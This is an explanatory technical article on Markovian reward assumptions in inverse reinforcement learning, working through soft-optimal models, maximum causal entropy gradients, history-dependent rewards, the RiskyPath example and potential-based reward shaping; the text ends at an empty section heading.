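# Markovian reward assumptions in inverse reinforcement learning

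## What is a Markovian reward, and what does inverse reinforcement learning try to recover?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from how it behaves. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a reward, a number the agent receives at each step, and an algorithm looks for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. In IRL, an observer starts with an agent that already behaves competently, such as a driver or a foraging animal, and looks for a reward that would account for the behaviour. Ng and Russell set out the problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, as a way to teach machines a skill by example and to find out what a natural system is optimising.

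In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is the largest published application of IRL. Researchers fitted a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. The survey also covers dynamic discrete choice, the economists' version of the problem, which uses nearly the same mathematics to infer people's preferences from sequences of decisions.

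Most IRL methods look for a Markovian reward (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024, *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*). A Markovian reward depends only on the current state and action (and possibly the next state), not on what came before. A driver's dislike of steep hills is Markovian if each hill is equally unpleasant whatever road led to it. If a driver wants one scenic stretch on the way home but finds a second one tedious, the reward is not Markovian unless the state records whether the driver has already had one.

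### The forward problem and the inverse problem

The standard setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a distribution μ over starting states, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), a reward function r(s, a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A state describes everything in the agent's situation that affects its next options and their consequences. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state.

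An episode unfolds one step at a time. The agent starts in s₀ and picks a₀ according to its policy, the environment moves it to s₁, the agent picks a₁, and so on. The complete sequence τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …) is a trajectory. Its probability is a product, which Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write in essentially this form:

p(τ) = μ(s₀) × ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

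The return of the trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards:

G(τ) = Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as an immediate one, while timing makes no difference when γ = 1. An optimal policy maximizes expected return.

In the inverse problem, r is unknown. The observer knows the states, actions, transition probabilities and (usually) the discount factor, and has either the demonstrator's policy or, more realistically, a sample of trajectories. The transition factors in p(τ) don't depend on the reward, so only the policy factors provide evidence about it. The observer therefore also needs a rule connecting rewards to policies, and the quality of the inferred reward depends on that rule. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2024) lists several that the field has used: the demonstrator acts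 optimally, acts optimally to within some margin, or merely favours better actions.

### Four assumptions that travel together

Someone who models a demonstrator with an MDP usually makes four assumptions in one breath.

- Markovian dynamics: given the current state and action, the earlier history makes no difference to the probabilities of the next state.
- Markovian reward: the reward at step t is r(sₜ, aₜ), or r(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), with no earlier states or actions in the brackets.
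- Stationary policy: the demonstrator chooses by π(a | s), using the current state alone, and by the same rule at every step.
- Expected discounted sum: the demonstrator ranks policies by the expected value of G(τ), and by nothing else about the distribution of outcomes.

These are separate claims, and each can fail while others hold. The claims about dynamics and reward are the easiest to separate. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996), in *Rewarding Behaviors*, remarked that for a robot it is usually not hard to find a state space in which actions have Markovian effects, but natural rewards often depend on behaviour over time. They defined a decision process that keeps the Markovian dynamics P(s′ | s, a) but lets the reward be a function R(s₀, …, sₙ) of all the states so far. In other settings the dynamics are non-Markovian too. Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient Methods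 for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a chatbot. A user's "yes" means nothing without the earlier turns, and the user's next utterance and satisfaction both depend on the whole conversation.

Stationarity partly follows from the other items on the list. An MDP with an infinite horizon and discounted rewards always has an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic. Gaon and Brafman (2020) rely on this standard theorem in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*. The theorem no longer applies when there is a deadline, since the best action may depend on how many steps remain. It also doesn't apply when the reward depends on history. The best action may then depend on the past, which is why Bacchus and colleagues let policies map whole histories to actions.

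Stationary behaviour does not establish that the reward is Markovian. Suppose that each time an agent takes action A, it earns as many points as the number of times it has taken A so far, and that other actions earn nothing. This reward depends on the past, but the best policy is still stationary: take A every time.

History-dependent behaviour also does not establish that the reward is non-Markovian. In an example from Lazzati and Metelli, two routes lead to the same state, and the agent collects €1,000 on one route and nothing on the other. In that state, a safe action pays €50 and a risky one pays either €150 or nothing. Lazzati and Metelli expect most people to gamble if they arrive with the €1,000 and to play safe if they arrive with nothing. The payments and dynamics are both Markovian, but these people maximise the expected value of U(total reward) rather than the expected total reward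 itself. U is a curved utility function, so the appeal of a gamble depends on the money they already have.

Where reward ends and objective begins is to some extent a matter of bookkeeping. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from preferences over histories (and over gambles between histories) and treat the expected cumulative sum as an assumption in its own right. If the preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which are the usual consistency conditions in expected utility theory, then every history h has a utility u(h), and the agent prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected utility. Now define the reward for a new step t, coming after history h, as the change in utility that it brings:

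r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

When these rewards are summed over an episode without discounting, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the utility of the full history minus a constant. So any goal that satisfies the axioms can be written as an expected sum of rewards, provided that the rewards may depend on history. This includes the goal of the gambler with €1,000, whose reward at each step is U(total after the step) minus U(total before it). Requiring a sum therefore excludes no goals that the axioms allow, unless the reward must also be Markovian.

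### Coffee, and why the choice of state matters

The usual example of a history-dependent reward goes back to Bacchus and colleagues, and Gaon and Brafman use a simple version of it. A robot earns a reward for bringing coffee only if someone has asked for coffee and not yet received it. If the state records only whether someone is currently making a request and whether the robot is currently delivering, the reward depends on past states as well as the current one.

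Suppose a robot should be rewarded for delivering coffee only when someone has asked for it. One morning, a colleague asks for coffee at 9:00, nothing happens at 9:05, and the robot delivers at 9:10. On another morning, nobody asks, but the robot still delivers at 9:10. At that time, both mornings are in the same state, with no request under way and a delivery in progress, and the robot is taking the same action. The reward should be 1 on the first morning and 0 on the second. But a Markovian reward depends only on the current state and action, so it must be the same on both mornings and cannot express the task with these states. Gaon and Brafman point out that a learning agent that overlooks this may learn to make coffee always or never, regardless of requests, depending on how often people ask and how hard coffee is to make.

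Adding one variable to the state fixes this without changing the robot, the office or what the colleague wants. The variable is a flag meaning "ordered, not served", which a request switches on and a delivery switches off. The reward is then 1 for delivering while the flag is on and 0 otherwise, which is Markovian. The dynamics also stay Markovian, because a fixed rule determines the flag's new value from its old value and any current request or delivery.

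Whether a reward is Markovian therefore depends on how the state is described. *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (Rens and Raskin, 2020) gives a systematic way to enlarge the state so that a non-Markovian reward becomes Markovian. One of its examples is shutting down a nuclear plant, where operations must follow a fixed order. A small finite-state machine, called a reward machine, runs alongside the MDP and tracks progress through the task. Each new state pairs an MDP state with a node of the machine. Policies in the original process correspond one to one with policies in the enlarged process and earn the same expected return.

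The same relativity applies to behaviour. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, define a "history policy" by

π_h(a | s, τ) = π(a | s, u(τ))

where τ is here the sequence of states leading up to s, and u(τ) is the node that the machine has reached after reading it. The policy on the right uses only the current enlarged state. To an observer who sees s but not the node, the demonstrator seems to act on its past, making coffee on some occasions and not on others when everything visible is the same.

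Every reward is Markovian if the state includes the entire history, but there are then too many states to learn about each one separately. With 10 states and 5 actions, there are 50 state–action pairs per step, and so up to 50⁵, or about 312 million, sequences of five steps. Hardly any of them would occur twice in a realistic data set, and without some further assumption about how histories resemble one another, what the observer learns about one doesn't help with the next. The Markov assumption also rules out no rewards when the state is the entire history, so it becomes a substantive claim only once somebody has fixed a smaller state.

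In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer who wrote the coffee rule knows which flag to add to the state, although Bacchus and colleagues warn that keeping the enlarged state small can take "considerable cleverness". The agents that Gaon and Brafman study don't know the rule, but they see when rewards arrive and can use that to infer it. In IRL, as Topper and colleagues stress, the observer sees no reward signal. The observer therefore has to choose a state representation before knowing which parts of the past the demonstrator cares about.

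### Soft-optimality

Whatever the state, the observer still needs a rule that connects rewards to policies. Exact optimality, the obvious candidate, works badly with real data because an optimal policy generally picks one action per state with certainty, whereas people in the same observed state do different things. A single observed action that is not optimal under a given reward has probability zero, which makes the probability of the whole data set zero, a problem Rawat and Rust call "statistical degeneracy."

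The common remedy is to model the demonstrator as soft-optimal. A soft-optimal agent maximises expected return plus a bonus for randomness, and the bonus at each step is the entropy of its choice, −Σₐ π(a | s) log π(a | s). The entropy is 0 for a certain choice and about 0.69 for a fair coin-flip between two actions. The policy that maximises the combined total has a simple form:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

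Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and continuing soft-optimally, including later bonuses, and V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) makes the probabilities sum to one. Both come from a backward recursion over time steps, and with a finite horizon both also depend on the step. The action probabilities in a state depend only on differences in Q. If there are two actions with Q values of 2 and 1, the agent takes the better one about 73% of the time. If the values are equal, it takes each half the time.

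Since an exponential is never zero, every available action has positive probability. Gleave and Toyer give this as a main reason for using the model. It treats a demonstrator's lapses as random mistakes, so it allows any set of demonstrations, even one that is not perfectly optimal for any non-trivial reward. Better actions are still exponentially more likely, so the demonstrations still carry information about the reward. If the entropy bonus has a weight σ, a σ near zero brings back strict optimality and a very large σ makes choices random. Fixing σ = 1 only sets the units of reward.

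Rawat and Rust doubt that anybody wants to be random, and the economists they survey derive the same formula without assuming it. In the economists' version, the agent optimises exactly, but its reward includes small shocks that the observer cannot see. If the shocks follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution and are independent from step to step, the agent's choices look soft-optimal to the observer. The two accounts give the same choice probabilities, although they differ on how the agent decides.

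Gleave and Toyer call maximum causal entropy IRL the most popular formulation of the problem. It fits a reward by treating the demonstrator as soft-optimal and maximising the likelihood of its actions. Ziebart and colleagues, who introduced it, allowed non-Markovian dynamics and features of whole trajectories, and derived the Markovian version as a simpler special case. Soft-optimality does not require a Markovian reward, but it makes a mistaken Markov assumption harder to notice. Because the model gives every action positive probability, no single demonstration can rule it out, even when it fits the data poorly.

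### A two-step example

A small problem is enough to compare the two kinds of reward. It has one state and two actions, A and B. The agent makes two decisions, and then the episode ends. There is no discounting (γ = 1). The state never changes, so at the second decision it contains no information about the first action.

Consider two possible rewards. The Markovian one pays θ each time the agent takes A and nothing for B, where θ is an unknown number that may be negative. The history-dependent one pays nothing at the first step, and at the second step pays 1 if the two actions differ and 0 if they match. The four possible trajectories then have these returns:

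| Actions | Return if each A pays θ | Return if differing actions pay 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | 2θ | 0 |
| A, B | θ | 1 |
| B, A | θ | 1 |
| B, B | 0 | 0 |

As with the coffee, adding a record of the first action to the state would make the second reward Markovian. The agent would then make its second decision in the state "took A" or the state "took B". An observer who has only the single original state, and who fits a value of θ to an agent that is rewarded for switching, is using the wrong model.

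## Where does the Markov assumption enter the gradient?

In maximum causal entropy IRL, the observer guesses a reward and repeatedly adjusts it by comparing how a soft-optimal agent would behave under it with what the demonstrator did. The gradient of the log-likelihood gives the direction of each adjustment. For any reward, Markovian or not, this gradient is an average over the demonstrator's trajectories minus an average over the model's. The Markov assumption makes the second average quick to compute and also determines which facts about the demonstrations affect the gradient.

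### Matching features

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features that the observer can measure, r_θ(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a). For a driver, φ might list the minutes a road takes, the metres it climbs and the toll, and θ holds the driver's weight for each. The return is then a weighted sum too:

G_θ(τ) = θ·F(τ), where F(τ) = Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ)

The Markov assumption already enters here, because F(τ) sums features that each describe a single step. Such a sum can measure the total metres climbed, but not whether the route had exactly one scenic stretch, unless the state includes a count of the scenic stretches so far.

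A policy with the same expected F(τ) as the demonstrator also earns the same expected return under the demonstrator's true weights, whatever they are. An observer could therefore match the demonstrator's performance without knowing the weights. But more than one policy can match the expected feature totals. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, point out that usually no optimal policy reproduces the totals, while many random ones do. They choose the most random policy that matches, and prove that this choice minimises the worst-case log loss in predicting the demonstrator's actions.

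The maximum causal entropy method was tested on five clumsy demonstrations of a simulated helicopter trying to hover. An older method, which looks for a reward that makes the demonstrations optimal, produced a poor controller because no such reward existed. The controller built from the maximum causal entropy reward did at least as well as the demonstrations, and often better.

"Most random" here means having the highest causal entropy:

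H(π) = E_π[−Σₜ γᵗ log πₜ(aₜ | sₜ)]

Causal entropy measures the randomness of each action given what the agent knows when it acts, but not the randomness of the environment. Gleave and Toyer show that the ordinary entropy of a whole trajectory is the causal entropy plus the entropy of the state transitions, so maximising the ordinary entropy would favour actions just because their outcomes are uncertain.

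The feature-matching problem is then to maximise H(π) subject to E_π[F(τ)] = E_D[F(τ)], where E_D is the average over the demonstrator's trajectories.

### From the Lagrangian to the soft value

The standard way to handle such a constraint is to attach a price to violating it. With one price per feature, collected in a vector θ, the Lagrangian is

Λ(π, θ) = H(π) + θ·(E_π[F(τ)] − E_D[F(τ)])

For a fixed θ, the demonstrator's term is a constant, so the policy that maximises Λ also maximises E_π[θ·F(τ)] + H(π), which is expected return plus an entropy bonus. This is the soft-optimal agent's objective, with θ as the reward weights. The reward comes out of the matching problem, and we don't have to assume at the start that the demonstrator prefers to act randomly.

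We can find the policy by working backwards from the last step. The derivation relies mainly on a short identity from Kang (2026), *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*. For any list of numbers xₐ, one per action, the probabilities qₐ that maximise Σₐ qₐxₐ plus the entropy of q are qₐ = exp(xₐ) / Σ_b exp(x_b), and the maximum is log Σ_b exp(x_b).

At the last step, xₐ is just the reward for action a. One step earlier, it is the reward plus the discounted value of whatever state comes next. Repeating this gives the soft value recursion, starting from V_T = 0 after the final step:

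Qₜ(s, a) = r_θ(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) Vₜ₊₁(s′)

The identity also accounts for the soft-optimal agent's formulas, Vₜ(s) = log Σₐ exp Qₜ(s, a) and πₜ(a | s) = exp(Qₜ(s, a) − Vₜ(s)).

The Markov assumption matters most in the term Vₜ₊₁(s′), which depends on the next state and not on anything earlier. Two trajectories that reach s′ at the same time have the same possible futures because the dynamics are Markovian, and those futures have the same value because the reward is Markovian. If either assumption fails, one value per state at each time step is not enough.

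Ziebart and his co-authors start from a more general problem, in which features can depend on whole trajectories. They reach the same recursion by assuming that the dynamics are Markovian and, "for explanatory simplicity", that the features split into a sum over steps. The Markovian reward in the familiar version of the method therefore comes from an assumption made to simplify the explanation, which also reduces the computation required, as shown below.

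Ziebart and colleagues treat the matching problem as convex, meaning that it has no misleading local optima, while Gleave and Toyer say that it is not convex in general. The claims differ because the two formulations have different variables. Ziebart and colleagues optimise over the product of action probabilities along a whole sequence, and expected features are linear in that product. Gleave and Toyer optimise over each step's probabilities separately, and expected features depend on products of those probabilities.

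With an infinite horizon, the recursion has no last step to start from. Kang proves that each pass multiplies the largest error in Q by at most γ, so repeated passes converge to a unique answer from any starting point. With γ = 0.9, 44 passes cut the error at least a hundredfold.

### The gradient

What remains is to choose θ. Take γ = 1 for the moment. The log-probability of a demonstrated trajectory is the sum of Qₜ(sₜ, aₜ) − Vₜ(sₜ) over its steps, plus transition terms that don't involve θ. Substituting the recursion for Q turns each step's contribution into

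r_θ(sₜ, aₜ) + E[Vₜ₊₁(s′) | sₜ, aₜ] − Vₜ(sₜ)

If the demonstrator's transitions follow P, then on average the expected next value equals the value of the state that actually comes next. Each step's "next value" cancels the following step's "current value", and only the first one survives:

L(θ) = E_D[G_θ(τ)] − V₀(s₀) + constant

So a reward is likely, given the data, if the demonstrator earns a lot under it compared with what a soft-optimal agent could get. With γ < 1, Gleave and Toyer reach the same expression by raising each action's probability to the power γᵗ. The result is no longer a proper probability distribution, but its gradient is still the one feature matching requires.

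The derivative of log Σₐ exp Qₜ(s, a) is the average of the derivatives of Q, weighted by the policy's own probabilities. Applying this at each step in turn shows that the derivative of V₀ is the expected discounted sum of reward derivatives under the model's policy. Hence

∇L(θ) = E_D[Σₜ γᵗ ∇r_θ(sₜ, aₜ)] − E_θ[Σₜ γᵗ ∇r_θ(sₜ, aₜ)]

where E_θ is the average over trajectories that the soft-optimal policy for r_θ would produce. When the reward is linear in its features, ∇r_θ is just φ, and the gradient is the demonstrator's feature totals minus the model's. It vanishes when they match, which was the original constraint.

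Because each term involves only one state and one action, the observer can collect all the terms for the same pair. Write d(s, a) for the occupancy, the expected discounted number of visits to that pair. Then

∇L(θ) = Σ_(s, a) [d_D(s, a) − d_θ(s, a)] ∇r_θ(s, a)

Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates*, write the gradient this way and show that the nested fixed-point algorithm, which the economist John Rust developed for dynamic discrete choice, follows the same gradient. This last rearrangement needs a Markovian reward. It compresses the demonstrations into one number per state–action pair and discards the order of events. Two demonstrators with the same occupancy therefore produce the same gradient at every θ, even if one always does in the morning what the other does at night.

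Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that maximising the likelihood and matching features are equivalent given unlimited data, but on a finite sample they are guaranteed to agree only if the environment is deterministic. In a random environment, luck can affect the feature-matching estimate. Suppose a demonstrator accepts an even gamble ten times and wins seven. The likelihood depends only on the ten acceptances, but feature matching also compares the seven wins with the five the model predicts, and raises the weight on winning. However, the feature-matching objective is convex and the likelihood in general is not, so it is unclear whether anyone can maximise the likelihood efficiently in a random environment.

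### The two-step example with the Markovian reward

Take the problem with one state, two decisions and a reward of θ for each A. At the second decision, Q is θ for A and 0 for B, so V = log(exp θ + 1). At the first decision, both actions lead to that same V, which cancels out of the comparison. The agent therefore takes A with the same probability both times:

π(A) = exp θ / (1 + exp θ)

The derivative of the reward is 1 for A and 0 for B, so the gradient is the demonstrators' average number of A's minus the model's:

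∇L(θ) = (average number of A's) − 2 exp θ / (1 + exp θ)

Suppose the demonstrators choose A an average of 1.5 times per episode. At θ = 0 the model chooses each action half the time, so it averages one A per episode and the first gradient is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. Adding the full gradient to θ at each update moves it from 0 to 0.5, then to about 0.76 and 0.89. The updates shrink as θ approaches ln 3, or about 1.10, where exp θ = 3 and π(A) = 0.75.

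This calculation doesn't use the order of the actions or whether the demonstrators who took A first also took it second. A gradient of zero means that the counts agree, but the model could still be wrong.

### Features of the whole trajectory

Now let the reward depend on the history hₜ = (s₀, a₀, …, sₜ), and keep the dynamics Markovian. The recursion looks almost the same:

Q(hₜ, a) = r_θ(hₜ, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | sₜ, a) V(hₜ, a, s′)

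V(hₜ) = log Σₐ exp Q(hₜ, a)

The cancellation of values along a trajectory still works, since it never mattered what V depended on, only that each value appeared once with a plus and once with a minus. Differentiating V also goes through as before. The gradient is

∇L(θ) = E_D[∇G_θ(τ)] − E_θ[∇G_θ(τ)]

In the linear case this is again E_D[F(τ)] − E_θ[F(τ)], with F now free to be any feature of the whole trajectory.

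In the two-step problem with the switching reward, the agent earns w at the second step if its two actions differ. After a first A, Q is w for B and 0 for A. After a first B, Q is w for A and 0 for B. The second decision therefore needs two sets of values, where the Markovian reward needed one. V is log(1 + exp w) after either first action, so the agent is indifferent at the first step and then switches with probability exp w / (1 + exp w). The gradient with respect to w is the share of demonstrations that switch, minus this probability. If 90% of them switch, the solution is w = ln 9, or about 2.2.

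Longer problems are another matter. The table compares the two cases for an environment with 16 states and 4 actions, over 10 steps.

| | Markovian reward | History-dependent reward |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Sum of terms r(sₜ, aₜ) | Any function of the trajectory |
| Where the soft value is stored | One per state and time | One per history |
| Entries in the example | 160 | Up to 64¹⁰, about 10¹⁸ |
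| Gradient | Difference of expectations, which reduces to a difference of occupancies | Difference of expectations |

A computer that processed a billion histories a second would need about 36 years to go through all 64¹⁰ of them, and it would have to do so again for every gradient step. That count is an upper limit, because most environments don't allow every state to follow every other. If each action has only one possible outcome, there are 16 × 4¹⁰ histories, or about 17 million, which is feasible. Each step added to the history still multiplies that number by four, while the Markovian table gains only 16 entries.

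Small versions of the history recursion work. Ziebart and colleagues fitted a policy that uses the full history to simulated data on a mechanic repairing a car that won't start. The mechanic can't see which part is broken and has to remember earlier test results. Their model predicted the next action better than one based on how often each action had occurred before, even with about a tenth of the training data. The mechanic's reward was still Markovian given the car's hidden condition, so the policy depended on history only because the mechanic couldn't see that condition.

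*Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2019) handles history-dependent rewards by including the entire history in the state, since the observer doesn't yet know which part matters. The enlarged state then has to be reduced, and a compact encoding of the history is the obvious candidate for doing so.

The same explosion occurs in other fields. In *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration* (2022), the agent's task is to cover its environment evenly in a single trial, which also requires a policy with memory. The paper proposes basing the policy on only a sliding window of recent steps, summarising the past with a recurrent neural network, or using tree search to pick the next action without computing the whole policy. In the example above, a window holding the current state and the previous state and action has 1,024 possible contents,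 which is manageable, but it leaves out a coffee order that came in two steps ago. Such shortcuts have to approximate the standard set by Kar and colleagues, which is the best expected return over all randomised policies that may use the full history.

### Deterministic environments

If every action has a certain outcome, the model simplifies a good deal. The expected next value is then exactly the value that comes next, so the cancellation holds for each trajectory and not just on average. With γ = 1 and a fixed starting state, what remains is

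p(τ) = exp(G_θ(τ)) / Z

for every trajectory that the environment allows, where Z is the sum of exp(G_θ) over all of them. A trajectory's probability depends on its return and nothing else. It makes no difference how the return was put together, so a history-dependent reward fits into the formula without any change.

Both versions of the two-step example confirm this. With θ = ln 3, the four returns in the Markovian case are 2 ln 3, ln 3, ln 3 and 0. Their exponentials are 9, 3, 3 and 1, which sum to 16, so the probabilities are 9/16, 3/16, 3/16 and 1/16. Two independent choices with π(A) = 3/4 give the same probabilities. In the switching case, the exponentials are 1, exp w, exp w and 1, so the share of switching trajectories is again exp w / (1 + exp w).

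This trajectory-level model is the older maximum entropy IRL, which Ziebart and others published in 2008 and which is still in use. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the gradient as a difference between two averages of ∇R(τ), where R(τ) is the reward of a whole trajectory. This formula allows rewards that can't be broken down into rewards for individual states, but the paper gives each state its own reward.

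One reason to keep the restriction is that it makes Z, which is still a sum over trajectories, faster to compute. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that computing Z directly takes time exponential in the length of the path. Their algorithm splits each path at one transition into a prefix and a suffix. If the reward is Markovian, the total weight of all suffixes depends only on the state where they begin, so one calculation works for every prefix that ends there. The time then grows only linearly with the length of the longest demonstration. A history-dependent reward prevents this reuse because the same suffix can have different weights after different prefixes.

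### RiskyPath

It is tempting to carry the simple formula over to random environments by multiplying in the transition probabilities:

p̂(τ) ∝ [∏ₜ P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)] × exp(G_θ(τ))

The temptation is stronger for anybody with a history-dependent reward, since the formula seems to avoid the recursion over histories. Gleave and Toyer use an example called RiskyPath, simplified from Ziebart's thesis, to show what goes wrong. An agent can take a safe route to its goal, through a halfway state, or try a shortcut. The shortcut leads to the goal half the time and into a pit the other half. The goal is worth 1 and the pit −100. Without discounting, the formula gives these weights:

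| Trajectory | Chance, given the action | Return | Weight | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe route, goal | 1 | 1 | 2.72 | 67% |
| Shortcut, goal | 0.5 | 1 | 1.36 | 33% |
| Shortcut, pit | 0.5 | −100 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | about 0% |

According to the formula, a third of the agent's trips use the shortcut, and nearly all of them succeed. No real policy can do this, because half of all attempts at the shortcut end in the pit. A soft-optimal agent values the shortcut at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−100) = −49.5 and the safe route at 1, so it takes the shortcut about once in 10²² trips.

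Writing the transition probability inside the exponential makes the error visible, because the probability becomes an extra term, log P, in the return. The imagined agent can then choose the lucky outcome for a penalty of log 2, about 0.69, and never face the unlucky one. With enough discounting (γ below about 0.31 in this example), it even prefers the shortcut, because the safe route takes a step longer.

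The formula also distorts the reward when it is used for inference. Suppose that out of 100 trips a demonstrator takes the safe route 98 times and the shortcut twice, reaching the goal once and falling into the pit once. The two shortcut outcomes are equally common because each has a 50% chance, but the formula can only fit this by giving the pit the same reward as the goal. With the goal's reward fixed at 1, it must then give the halfway state a reward of about 3.9 to fit the 98 safe trips. A soft-optimal model can fit the same data with no reward for the halfway state and a reward of about −6.8 for the pit.

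Snoswell and colleagues defend the formula by proving that, among all distributions over trajectories that match the demonstrator's features, it gives the one closest to the environment's own dynamics (as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence). Their proof replaces a heuristic argument for random environments. But it covers all distributions over trajectories, including those that no policy could produce, so it doesn't answer the objection from RiskyPath. Prediction tests also support that objection. Ziebart and colleagues compared the causal model with one that includes the log P penalty, using simulated chases between three agents in a four-by-four grid where attempts to move sometimes failed. The causal model consistently predicted the agents' actions better. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) likewise warns that the non-causal version can produce policies that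 seek out the most random parts of the environment.

*Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) still uses the formula. It assumes that demonstrations come from a soft-optimal policy and writes their likelihood as transition probabilities times the exponential of return. In general, this likelihood follows from soft optimality only when transitions are deterministic. When the reward depends on history and transitions are random, the correct model is still the recursion over histories, or an approximation to it.

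### Sampling and neural rewards

The gradient depends on the model's trajectories only through the average of ∇G_θ, which can be estimated from a sample. A few thousand simulated trajectories may be enough, even if 10¹⁸ are possible. The gradient formula is the same if the reward is a neural network instead of a weighted sum of features, although Gleave and Toyer note that the original justification by feature matching no longer applies when the reward is non-linear. Differentiating G_θ(τ) is routine even if the network takes the whole history as input.

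The difficulty moves to producing the sample, because the trajectories must come from a policy that is soft-optimal for the current reward. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) describes the classic arrangement as a "nested reward-policy loop", in which each reward update requires a full run of reinforcement learning, and aims to avoid it. Economists have approximations that need less computation. Those that Sanghvi and colleagues analyse replace the optimal soft value with one computed from a direct estimate of the demonstrator's policy, so most updates need no dynamic programming. But the observer can only make that estimate after seeing the demonstrator in the same situation several times, which happens with states but rarely with long histories.

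Guided cost learning (2016) samples trajectories from a convenient policy q and weights each one by exp(G_θ(τ)) / q(τ) to correct for the mismatch between q and the target distribution. After each change to the reward, a few steps of reinforcement learning bring q closer to that distribution, but q never has to be exactly optimal. The weights use the formula for deterministic environments, so the method also has the RiskyPath problem in random environments.

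A related approach trains a classifier to tell the demonstrator's trajectories from the model's, with the reward built into the classifier. The version that classifies whole trajectories doesn't require a Markovian reward. But according to *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), optimising over whole trajectories gives high variance, which is why adversarial IRL classifies single state–action pairs instead. A thousand-step demonstration then provides a thousand training examples rather than one. The Markov assumption is used here to reduce noise, and has little to do with beliefs about the demonstrator.

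Newer methods mostly keep the Markov assumption. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) alternates between improving the policy and adjusting a reward r(s, a), and the loop-free method also recovers a reward on single states and actions. Such methods can represent very complicated preferences about the current state and action, but a larger network doesn't help them represent preferences about the past unless the state records it.

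In language modelling, the state records the past. *rePIRL* (2026), which infers rewards for reasoning from expert solutions, defines the state as the prompt plus every token written so far, and each action appends one more token. A rule such as "don't repeat an argument already made" is then Markovian, and the deterministic formula applies because each action leads to exactly one next state. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adapts adversarial IRL to the same kind of problem, and trains the model on its own sampled trajectories using the learned reward. Only one sequence of tokens leads to each state, so there are still as many states as histories. A table of soft values would be useless here, so the method depends on how well the network generalises from the texts it has seen to those it hasn't.

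## How much of a Markovian reward does behaviour reveal?

Even if the demonstrator's reward is Markovian and the observer knows the demonstrator's policy exactly, the observer can't recover the reward, because many different rewards produce the same policy. An agent may choose an action for its immediate reward or for the future reward it leads to, and the policy depends only on the sum of the two.

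Whether this matters depends on what the reward is for. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that merely imitating a demonstrator doesn't require the true reward, but learning the demonstrator's preferences does. Predicting what the demonstrator would do if circumstances changed also requires it.

### Potential shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked how a designer can change a reward without changing the behaviour it leads to. Designers often add small rewards to speed up learning, but these can lead to the wrong behaviour. A robot that gets a point for every step towards its goal, and loses nothing for stepping away, can collect points forever by walking back and forth.

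One kind of hint is always safe. Take any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and add its discounted change to the reward:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a trajectory, the added terms sum to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels, as does every later term except the last. After T steps, this leaves γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If Φ is bounded and γ is below 1, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows. If episodes end, Φ has to be zero in the final states. The return therefore changes by −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. Since the agent doesn't choose where it starts, this change is the same for all policies and their ranking stays the same.

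The proof also covers soft-optimal agents, because the entropy bonus depends on the policy and not on the reward. Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022) derive this version in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*. The proof requires a constant discount factor per step, so the ambiguity takes a different form when the demonstrator discounts in another way.

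The proof does not use the transition probabilities, so shaping is safe in every environment with the same states and discount factor. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, except multiplying it by a positive number, can lead to worse policies unless the designer knows something more about the environment.

### The full ambiguity for a soft-optimal agent

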